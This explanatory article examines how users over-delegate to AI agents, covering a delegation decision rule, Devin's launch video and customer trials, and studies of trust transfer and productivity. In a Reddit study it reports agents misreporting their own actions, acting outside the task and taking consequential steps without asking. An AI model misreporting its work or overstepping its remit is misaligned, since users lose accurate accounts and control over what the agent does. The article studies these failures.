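# Over-Delegation to AI Agents: How Users Misjudge What Agents Can Safely Do

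## What it means to delegate to an AI agent, and when it is safe

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, operating a web browser, editing files or sending messages. Most agents today combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a program that connects the model to its tools. The model proposes a step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the agent returns finished work or gets stuck. Delegation means giving an agent a task. Over-delegation means giving it a task, or a degree of freedom or access, that its reliability and the user's checking do not justify.

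Delegating a task differs from taking advice. Someone who asks a chatbot which flight to take still has to buy the ticket and will probably notice a wrong date while doing so, but someone who tells an agent to book the flight may only find the mistake on the receipt. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because an agent may plan and carry out actions itself. The user also gives up control over details. When a user tells an agent to fix a piece of code, an example from *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides which changes to make and how to describe them afterwards.

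*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that delegation also assigns authority and responsibility. People who delegate to today's agents give them authority but keep most of the responsibility themselves, since nobody can sue or dismiss an agent. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) accordingly models a worker who hands over the execution of a task but still answers for the outcome.

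### What agents can do in late 2026

Anyone who still thinks of agents as they were in 2024 will underrate them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. In January 2026, the leading model on METR's software tasks succeeded about half the time at work that takes an engineer about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR updated its measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would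 take a skilled researcher a few days.

The same agents do much worse at other work. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's figures also vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. An agent that can complete a week-long task can therefore fail at a different kind of task that takes only an afternoon. This is probably partly because developers can most easily train models on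 tasks where a computer can check the answer.

### Trust, reliance and the forms of over-delegation

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone or something else does, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on an agent's work or letting the agent act. An engineer with a deadline may rely on an agent she doesn't think much of, and a user who thinks highly of an agent may still read every line of code it writes. Damage comes from reliance, so surveys of how much people trust agents do not establish whether they use them safely.

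Reliance on an agent is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability on the task. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, defines over-reliance as following or delegating to AI despite evidence that it is unreliable, and under-reliance as rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well. Irlenbusch adds that usage alone reveals neither, because calibrated users rely heavily on a dependable system. Users can also over-rely through no fault of their own, when they have no sign of the agent's weakness. IBM's *Over- or under-reliance on AI agents risk for AI* (2025) says users find calibration difficult partly because agents are increasingly autonomous and may be opaque. Researchers have since developed ways to measure these concepts as rates.

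Over-delegation takes three forms. Users give agents tasks the agents cannot do reliably. Users also stop monitoring work that still needs monitoring, which researchers on cockpit automation studied as "complacency" long before AI agents existed. Finally, they give agents too much access, such as a password to a company's live customer records when the task needs only a copy of one table.

Few people set out to over-delegate. In a survey of 289 US adults with experience of AI by Wheeler and colleagues, respondents often wanted an agent to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. But the survey asked about imagined scenarios, and people who want to oversee an agent may not do so when they are busy.

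Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 instances in which an agent did not behave as its user expected. In 10.3% of these, the agent misreported its own actions, for example by saying it had updated a file when it had not. In 7.5% it acted outside the task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. The researchers excluded cases in which the agent simply lacked the ability, so the figures are of little use for studying tasks that are too hard for agents. The figures are also a poor guide to how often each failure happens, because they depend on what people choose to post.

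### A rule for deciding

Whether a particular act of delegation makes sense depends on what the user stands to gain and lose. A user should delegate when

pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − C > W

p is the chance that the agent succeeds, and V is the value of success. The agent fails with chance 1 − p. The user catches a share d of these failures and discards the work. The remaining share, 1 − d, goes uncaught, and each of those failures causes a loss of L. C is the effort of instructing the agent and checking its work. W is the net value of doing the task oneself, and the left side must exceed both W and zero.

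Rearranging the inequality gives the success rate that the agent must exceed:

p > (W + C + (1 − d)L) / (V + (1 − d)L)

Suppose a finished task is worth $100 to a user, instructing the agent and checking its work cost $10, and doing the task themselves would net the user $40. If the agent fails and the user catches the failure, the work is worth nothing.

| Loss from an uncaught failure (L) | Share of failures caught (d) | Success rate the agent must exceed |
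|---|---|---|
| $0 | any | 50% |
| $1,000 | none | 95.5% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 91.7% |
| $1,000 | 80% | 83.3% |
| $10,000 | 80% | 97.6% |

The same agent can thus be a sensible choice for one task and a reckless one for another. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is good enough for the harmless task. For the task that risks $1,000, it is good enough if the user catches four out of five failures, but not if the user doesn't check.

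The example leaves out the value a user can often recover by doing the task by hand after catching a failure. If that recovers the full $40, the required rate in the fourth row falls from 83.3% to 81.3%. The example also leaves out the higher cost of more thorough checking. If catching 80% of failures raised C from $10 to $30, the required rate would rise to 90%, still well below the 95.5% required with no checking.

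Expected-value reasoning of this kind is older than AI agents. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a criterion for assigning failure detection to a person or a machine, based on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm and how serious those errors are. In the most similar current model, by Huang and colleagues, the worker also chooses how hard to check, with diminishing returns to extra effort. They prove that a tiny difference in a worker's skill at catching errors can change whether it is best to do a task by hand, delegate it with checks, or delegate it with none.

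### How users get the quantities wrong

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, an uncaught failure costs $1,000, and the user catches 80% of failures. Delegating is then worth $60 on average, compared with $40 for doing the task oneself. Misjudging just one of these quantities can eliminate that value. With the others unchanged, delegating is worth nothing if the agent actually succeeds only 70% of the time, if an uncaught failure actually costs $4,000, or if the user actually catches only 20% of failures. Each mistake needs a different remedy. A more accurate account of the agent's abilities would help a user who overestimates its success rate, but not one who has stopped reading its work.

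The loss L depends heavily on what the agent can reach and whether anyone can reverse what it does. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) similarly contrasts reading data, which is low-risk, with deleting it. A user who thinks only about the errand can easily overlook this, because even for a trivial errand, the credential (a password, key or token) may give the agent access to much more than the errand requires.

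A single value of d can mislead because some failures are much easier to catch than others. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate short failure scenarios, and the kinds of failure they rated most severe tended to be those they expected to be hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The study measured these perceptions, not how many failures participants would have caught. If the pattern holds in practice, calculating the expected loss from an average d and an average L will underestimate it. Suppose that nine failures in ten are visible and cost $100 each, while the tenth is hidden and costs $9,100. The average loss is $1,000. A user who catches 80% of all failures, every one of them visible, might expect to lose $200 per failure. The actual expected loss is $920, so the agent must succeed more than 95.1% of the time, almost as often as with no checking.

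Over-delegation can happen without a mistake, because the person who delegates may not be the one who bears the loss. In an illustrative case from Huang and colleagues, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. If doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of the worker's effort, a worker who has estimated everything correctly is better off handing it over unchecked, but the employer ends up worse off.

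The chance of success p is hard to judge because agents have jagged reliability, meaning that they perform well on some tasks and poorly on others that look equally easy to a person. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Models of the generation that now helps to prove famous theorems sometimes get such questions wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every repeat and every close variant of a question correctly.

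The researchers picked questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the test overstates how often models get easy questions wrong in general. It also used single questions without tools, so it doesn't directly measure how agents perform at work. But the results do show that one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct, even when the next question is nearly the same. This matters to anyone who tries an agent once and then gives it a recurring job.

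*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic analysis of the same unevenness, explains why average scores mislead. Gans pictures a bridge whose spans are alternately two and eight metres long, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into an AI system's weak regions more often than a count of those regions suggests. Doubling the number of supports shortens every span but leaves the proportions the same, so a better model can keep surprising its users. In Gans's model, a user who knows where a tool is reliable can gain from it even when a user who knows only its average reliability would be right to refuse it.

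## Devin's launch video and how agents are advertised

Before people use an agent, they may get much of what they know about its chance of success from the company that sells it. Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition, is a good case because critics criticized its launch video in detail and customers later published their own results.

### The launch

Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, called Devin a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could work alongside an engineer or finish tasks alone for the engineer to review. Examples showed Devin building and publishing a website, training an AI model and fixing a bug in a mature open-source project. In another, it worked on a job from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Cognition called that video "Devin's Upwork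 Side Hustle", according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* also quotes Cognition as saying that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork".

Wu's post also reported Cognition's test of Devin on a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software. Devin resolved 13.86% of the sampled problems without help. The previous best was 1.96%, or 4.80% when testers told the model which files to edit.

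Devin therefore solved seven times as many problems as its predecessors but still failed at six out of seven. The comparison with older systems made it newsworthy, but someone deciding whether to delegate needs to know the failure rate. In the earlier example, the task is worth $100, and instructing and checking the agent takes $10 of effort. An agent that succeeds 14% of the time would net about $4 on average, even if its failures do no damage, while doing the task by hand nets $40.

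Some readers discounted the videos at once. Six days after the launch, Zvi (2024) wrote in *On Devin* that he assumed by default that all demos were "supremely cherry-picked".

### The criticism of the Upwork video

In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, published a detailed critique. His main objection was that Devin had done a different job from the one advertised. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client wanted instructions for running existing computer-vision models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the job description, which mentioned running the models but not the instructions, and told it to "figure it out". Devin wrote and debugged code and compiled a report. Viewers would have had to read the original posting closely to notice that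 the client had asked for something else.

One of the errors that Devin fixed on screen was in a file it had created. Devansh, a machine learning engineer, noticed the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box, which suggests that somebody at Cognition looked for a suitable job. Devansh also noticed that Devin had taken many hours. Brown took about 30 minutes to do what the client had asked for.

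In *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Tangermann quotes Brown as finding the work "kind of impressive". But Brown objected to Cognition's statement that viewers would see Devin get paid for doing work, which he called "just a lie". Neither Tangermann's article nor 80 Level's includes a response from Cognition.

### Customers try Devin

Cognition made Devin generally available in December 2024, starting at $500 a month. Answer.AI, an AI research lab, gave it 20 tasks over a month and published every result in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at three tasks and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive.

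| Kind of task | Succeeded | Inconclusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Do research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team's first two tasks both succeeded. Devin copied data from Notion, a note-taking application, into a Google spreadsheet, and it built a tracker of planetary positions for a team member who gave all the instructions from a phone. Only one of the other 18 tasks succeeded, and some of its code was wrong, though it was good enough as a research note. If the three successes had been randomly distributed among the 20 tasks, there would have been a less than 2% chance that the first two would both succeed. The team probably began with something easy, as most new users would, and a user who stopped after those two tasks would have seen no failures.

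Answer.AI's staff could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. None of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded, but with only three successes in 20 tasks, chance alone would produce that result about one time in seven. The trial is also too small to estimate Devin's success rate precisely, since three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 38%. Several tasks involved Answer.AI's own programming tools, which Devin handled badly despite ample documentation, so a company with more conventional software might have done better.

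The failures took up a lot of the team's time. One team member asked Devin to deploy several applications together in a way that Railway, a hosting service, does not support. Devin spent more than a day on this and made up Railway features that do not exist. Another team member worked for several hours on Devin's attempts at one feature, gave up, and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. In the rule for deciding, these hours belong to C, the cost of instructing and checking, and a buyer cannot estimate them from an advertisement. Some of the failures were not obvious. The colours on a sample web page Devin produced looked right, but when its user tried to change them, they turned out to come from the default theme, and Devin's own theme did nothing.

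An engineer at Liquid AI, another AI company, gave Devin ten tasks when it went on sale and described the results in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully succeeded at one task and partly at another, at a total cost of $212. The task it fully completed was the simplest of the ten, and it did so after the engineer had left some review comments.

Across the two trials, Devin fully succeeded at four of 30 tasks, or 13%, almost exactly the rate Cognition measured on SWE-bench. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and Cognition had had months to improve Devin. Still, a customer could have predicted these results much better from the benchmark figure in Wu's post than from the Upwork video.

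Liquid AI kept its subscription, and the same engineer still relied on Devin but gave it less to do at a time. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the engineer had learned to expect Devin to complete 30–50% of the work, and recommended splitting a big function into smaller ones that are easier to test.

### What one success can prove

Wu did not state how many Upwork jobs Devin had attempted, and this number matters more than anything visible in the video. Suppose an agent succeeds with chance p at each attempt and the company makes n independent attempts. The chance of getting at least one success to film is

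1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Agent's success rate (p) | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 14% | 14% | 53% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the company makes a single attempt, an agent with a 90% success rate is 6.4 times as likely to succeed as one with a 14% success rate. If the company makes 20 attempts and shows the best one, the first agent is only 1.05 times as likely to produce a successful demo. A viewer who doesn't know how many attempts the company made therefore learns very little from the video about how often the agent works.

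One success is weak evidence even when nobody has selected it. An agent that works only 5% of the time will still succeed on one attempt in 20, so by the usual 95% standard, a single success rules out only success rates below 5%. To rule out a rate of r, a user needs k successes in a row, where rᵏ is at most 0.05. In the earlier example of a task that risks $1,000, the agent had to succeed more than 83.3% of the time if the user caught four failures in five. A user would need 17 consecutive successes to be confident that the agent met that requirement. Without any checking, the required rate was 95.5%, and the user would need 65 consecutive successes.

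These calculations assume that the demo and the viewer's own work are equally difficult. If a company looks through 20 jobs and films the one that suits its agent, that assumption fails, and viewers can't estimate how the agent would do on their own work even if they know the number of attempts. Answer.AI's staff found something similar when tasks like their early successes failed. The term "software engineer" could add to the problem by leading people to generalise from one job to a whole occupation, although experiments would have to test whether trust spreads from task to task. Wu also wrote that Devin could carry out tasks requiring thousands of decisions, and small error rates add up over that many steps.

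An edited video can also hide human help. In Answer.AI's spreadsheet task, a person spent a few minutes setting up credentials on Google's website under Devin's guidance. That is a sensible way to use an agent, but Devin did not succeed alone, and a user who expects to leave it unattended may not get the same result.

Companies can show more of the mistakes their agents make and the checking they need. For a 2024 conference talk, Wu asked Devin to build a game in which players match conference speakers' names to their faces. According to AI Engineer, which organised the conference, the first version displayed each name with the photograph, which gave away the answer, and Wu acknowledged that he might not have specified the requirement precisely enough. The audience saw that a first attempt may need correcting and that someone has to check the result to find out.

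### Advertising beyond Devin

Leaving out the steps between request and result is common enough in AI advertising that researchers have named it "black boxing". In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) analysed 53 promotional videos that companies had posted on YouTube for generative AI products, which produce text, images, video or code. They identified six patterns of hype with 15 sub-categories, including black boxing, in which a video shows an input and a polished output but not the prompts or operations in between. Some companies also obscure these steps through vocabulary, selling functions under names such as "magic design" and "magic video".

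The researchers picked products for designers and other creative workers because hype was already evident there, so their sample doesn't show how common each pattern is in advertisements for agents. The videos are still worth taking seriously because creative workers largely teach themselves about these tools on YouTube and other social media, so a promotional video also serves as a lesson in what the product can do.

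In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) of Carnegie Mellon studied what happens when ordinary people try the advertised uses of AI agents. They first reviewed the marketing of 102 commercial agents and sorted the advertised uses into operating other software for the user, creating documents such as slides or websites, and finding and analysing information. Of the 102 products, 98 offered to retrieve information and 36 offered automation.

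They then recruited 31 people who had never used an agent to try Manus and OpenAI's Operator, two general-purpose agents that could control a web browser. Each session had time for two 20-minute tasks, drawn from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud as they worked, rated the agents on a standard usability questionnaire and answered questions afterwards.

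The researchers found five barriers:

- Participants could not predict what the agents were able to do, and some hesitated to send a prompt for fear of setting off a long and useless process.
- The agents expected trust before they had earned it, for example by asking people to sign in to their Google accounts.
- They did not adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved.
- They produced more text than people could follow.
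- They often failed to recognise their own limits, and would repeat a step that could not work.

Participants nevertheless liked the agents. Average usability scores ranged from 69.2 out of 100 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus. Most combinations of task and agent scored as "good" or "excellent". People generally completed their tasks, but the researchers had chosen tasks they knew to be simple and feasible. The researchers also thought novelty might explain some of the enthusiasm.

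Manus's slides earned the best score in the study, yet in almost all cases participants weren't ready to present them without editing. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error. Operator froze without a message, so many participants who used it did not realise that anything had gone wrong. Some blamed the website, and others blamed themselves. Users can evidently form a favourable first impression of an agent in 20 minutes even when it fails in front of them.

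Both agents are now old by the standards of the field, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT. The study is more useful as evidence about first-time users than about today's agents.

### Do demos lead to over-delegation?

Demos plausibly change what people later hand over to an agent, but this is an inference. Zhu and colleagues studied videos, not the people who watched them, and Shome and colleagues did not vary what their participants had seen beforehand.

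Research on how advertising affects trust is mixed. Shome and colleagues cite a study in which people's trust in a model depended on its stated accuracy as well as the accuracy they observed, which suggests that a seller's claims have some influence even on people who have tried the product. But they also cite research in which descriptions that emphasised a conversational agent's competence could make people less willing to adopt it. Several of their own participants were wary from the start, and refused to share passwords or planned to check everything by hand. The most worrying precedent is in semi-autonomous cars, where Zhu and colleagues point to cases in which companies exaggerated what the vehicles could do, and drivers trusted them too much and crashed. An experiment could test the effect of demos on delegation by showing some people a demo and others the full record of attempts,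 then comparing what each group delegates.

Regulators already treat exaggerated claims about AI as a consumer protection problem. The US Federal Trade Commission has issued guidance on AI advertising, and Zhu and colleagues list overstated capabilities and concealed risks among the practices it has criticised. The Upwork video would be hard to judge under any such standard. A false statement about payment is easy to identify, but much of the video's potential to mislead came from what it left out, and companies do not usually list their failed attempts in advertisements.

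### The case for demos

Some scholars whom Zhu and colleagues cite argue that a new technology must be hyped to attract the money and allies it needs to compete. A better defence is that a genuine success, even a carefully chosen one, proves the agent can do the task at least once. That was news in 2024, and an investor or a researcher may want to know it.

Later versions of Devin have also done much to justify the launch. The usual measure is the share of its pull requests (proposed changes to code) that people merge into their projects. G2, a software review site, lists a vendor-supplied figure of about 67%, up from about 34%. Amplifying, which tracks agents on public GitHub, the main website for sharing code, recorded 70.4% (58,822 of 83,590) between late August and mid-October 2026, up from 60.3% in the preceding eight weeks.

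Cognition (2026) has since reported annualised revenue of more than $1.4 billion and says that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day nearly doubled between September and early December. Rivals have also improved, as GPT-6 Astra's week-long tasks show.

The merge rate depends on users as well as on Devin, however, so it doesn't measure how often Devin succeeds. People choose which tasks to give Devin, and they have learned which ones suit it. In Amplifying's samples of about 12,600 recent pull requests, the number of people behind them fell from 1,756 to 1,220 between August and October, so experienced users may account for some of the rise. Merging a pull request also means relying on its code, so careless users push the rate up. Only 13.1% of the merged pull requests in the later period had a review recorded on GitHub. Some developers surely read the code without leaving a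 record, but these figures don't show how many.

Cognition's own descriptions of Devin became more specific as the product improved. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* rated Devin, after 18 months of use, "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution". Customers can learn far more about what to delegate from that rating than from "the first AI software engineer". In May 2026, Wu told an interviewer that the company had "never thought of this as replacing humans", Hong reported for DigitalToday.

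Devin's later progress did not help a customer who bought it in December 2024 because of the Upwork video, since delegation is only as safe as the agent is at the time. For the same reason, Answer.AI's results are a poor guide to today's Devin.

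## An experiment on carrying trust from one task to another

Someone who had seen only Devin's launch video, or only Answer.AI's two early successes with it, would have had to guess how well Devin would do other work. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people make such guesses. It found that people carry some of their trust in an AI system from one task to the next, though the effect in its data appears smaller than the headline figure.

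### The experiment

The researchers recruited 240 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They preregistered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Each participant worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. Participants completed ten rounds of each task, for a total of 7,200 rounds. The assistant followed a script in which it answered 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions correctly.

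In each round, participants chose to answer the question themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability. They also gave both ratings at the start of each task, before seeing the AI attempt it. Good performance earned a bonus of up to £3. Task order was random, so the researchers could compare people who reached the same task after different experiences.

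### How much trust carried over

The main analysis compared people's belief in the AI's accuracy at the end of one task with their belief at the start of the next. When belief at the end of a task was 10 points higher, belief at the start of the next was 3.0 points higher on average, or 4.3 points in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues conclude that users form a general impression of an AI system and apply it to unrelated work.

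These figures probably overstate how much trust people transferred. Someone who thinks well of AI in general will give high ratings at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if the first task has no influence on the second. Comparing each person only with themselves reduced the estimate from 3.0 points to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But that analysis probably underestimates the transfer. People who happen to start a task with a high guess also tend to finish it with a high rating, and with only two transitions per person this lowers the estimate.

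The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test. People who had just seen the AI get 90% of picture questions right began the next task about five points more optimistic than people who had just seen it get 30% of grammar questions right (95% confidence interval roughly three to eight points). General attitudes mattered at least as much. Each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation was associated with an opening belief 8.4 points higher, and people who knew more about AI were also more optimistic.

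Participants barely distinguished between the tasks in advance. Among people with the same closing belief from the previous task, average opening beliefs about the three tasks differed by at most three points, although the AI's accuracy differed by up to 60. Someone who doesn't know where an AI is weak will give it the wrong tasks even if no trust carries over.

### How slowly people learned

A mistaken opening belief would do little harm if people corrected it quickly. To judge how quickly they should have done so, the researchers used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Their model treats an opening belief as if it rested on n₀ imagined earlier answers. After answer number t, the belief should change by

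(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

Here f is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and m is the belief the rule gave before that answer. A larger n₀ makes the belief harder to shift. The researchers estimated n₀ by asking people at the start of each task what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one.

Suppose someone starts out thinking the AI has a 70% chance of answering correctly, and says that a correct answer would raise this to about 73% and a wrong one would lower it to about 64%. This is how they would respond if they had already seen ten answers, seven of them correct. If the AI then gets three of its ten real answers right, the total is ten out of 20, and their estimate should fall to 50%.

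Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The person in the example would end up estimating the AI's accuracy at about 60%, twice the true figure. Someone who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would still overestimate it by 20 points, so in this case the strong opening belief causes more of the error than the slow learning does.

n₀ came from participants' own predictions, so the result means that they reacted less than they had said they would. The exact fraction of the Bayesian step they took is less certain. It was 0.52 in the strictest analysis, which used only 3,430 updates, and a similar 0.47 to 0.49 when the researchers substituted default values for unusable replies, which allowed them to use 6,560. Careless replies to the hypothetical questions could also make people's learning look slower than it was.

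### Did people rely on belief or on performance?

People relied on the AI more when they believed in it more, even when its accuracy was the same. Within a given task, a belief in the AI 10 points higher was associated with about 20% higher odds of letting it answer. At the same level of belief in the AI, 10 more points of self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14%.

The AI's actual performance may have mattered too. When stated beliefs were the same, the odds of delegating were about 3.2 times as high for picture questions as for grammar. But each task had only one level of accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether people delegated picture questions more because the AI had a better record on them or because they found them harder to answer themselves.

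Using AI can also distort people's self-confidence, which they weigh against their trust in the AI. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, asked people to make diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of support. Unaided participants judged their own accuracy best. Those who handed over judgement alone became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

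### How far the results apply to agents

Biswas and colleagues studied beliefs about p, the chance that the AI succeeds in the rule for deciding. Their participants could lose only part of a small bonus, and letting an AI answer one question is a much smaller step than giving an agent an afternoon's work and access to one's files. People might judge each task more carefully if a mistake could destroy their data. But participants saw the correct answer after every round, whereas an agent's user may never discover an error, so false beliefs could last longer outside the laboratory.

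The simulated AI was also unusual because, at 30% accuracy, it did worse than random guessing on a grammar task with two possible answers. Real systems seldom fail so consistently, so their users would have fewer failures to learn from.

### Why carrying trust over works with people

Biswas and colleagues are too strict in counting any carry-over as irrational on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. If two abilities tend to go together, evidence about one is evidence about the other, and a stronger correlation justifies carrying over more trust. A manager who sees a new employee write an excellent report can reasonably expect that person to write competent emails.

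It is reasonable to carry some trust from one task to another with AI too, since a model that beats another at law questions will often beat it at chemistry. But a user who has already chosen a model needs to know which tasks to give it, and the model's general quality is a poor guide to that because its reliability varies sharply from task to task.

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), participants who watched a robot succeed or fail at one task also changed how much they trusted it with other tasks, though less for tasks of a different kind. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this effect with language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972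 examples across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, and they revised it more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, mixing answers from people with answers from AI systems without telling participants which was which. The more confident participants were that a person would get the next question right, the more often that person did. For AI systems, the link between participants' confidence and the system's accuracy was much less clear. In MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, Rambachan says that "these language models don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would".

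Users can therefore get worse results from a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user might give the first model only arithmetic and get no errors, but trust the second with all three. If the questions were evenly divided among the three subjects, a third of the second model's answers would be wrong.

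The researchers also looked for this effect in eight real models, using a program trained on the survey to predict what people would believe. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight when a user was willing to rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, but lowest when the user required 99%. The gap at 99% was small (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1). The results also depend on predicted beliefs, so they are weaker evidence than a record of people choosing tasks for these models.

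### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The idea of a jagged frontier comes from a field experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first described in September 2023 in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One task was to develop a new product and bring it to market. The other was a brand strategy case in which the right answer depended on combining spreadsheet data with subtle clues in interview notes.

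Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that on the product assignment, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On the brand case, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the brief lesson in writing prompts. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to accept its wrong conclusion. The lesson evidently did not teach them when to distrust the result.

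The experiment shows that experienced professionals can fail to notice when a task is beyond an AI, even when the task resembles their daily work. It doesn't show that success on one assignment caused over-reliance on the AI in the other, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared people with and without AI on each assignment and did not track how trust carried over between assignments.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might well solve the brand case. But recent models are still uneven, as their mistakes on Google DeepMind's elementary questions show. Better models may even make the remaining weaknesses harder to anticipate, because users see fewer early failures. Someone who tries ten similar tasks will see no failures 35% of the time if the AI succeeds at 90% of them, and 74% of the time if it succeeds at 97%. After ten successes, that person may trust the AI more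 than they should on a different kind of task.

### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

People can also misjudge how much an AI system helps them, even when it does no damage. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

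| Estimate | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. They could ignore the AI whenever they expected it not to help, so the delay came largely from their own choices about when to use it. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the developers' own estimate is well outside that range. Becker and colleagues caution that the slowdown may be specific to developers who know a large, demanding project very well. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before.

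The developers misjudged the benefit of using AI, not its safety. In the rule for deciding, their error was in C, the effort of instructing the AI and checking its work. Their projects had strict standards, other developers typically reviewed the changes, and the code they accepted rarely contained mistakes. An agent can also be dangerous even when it saves a user hours.

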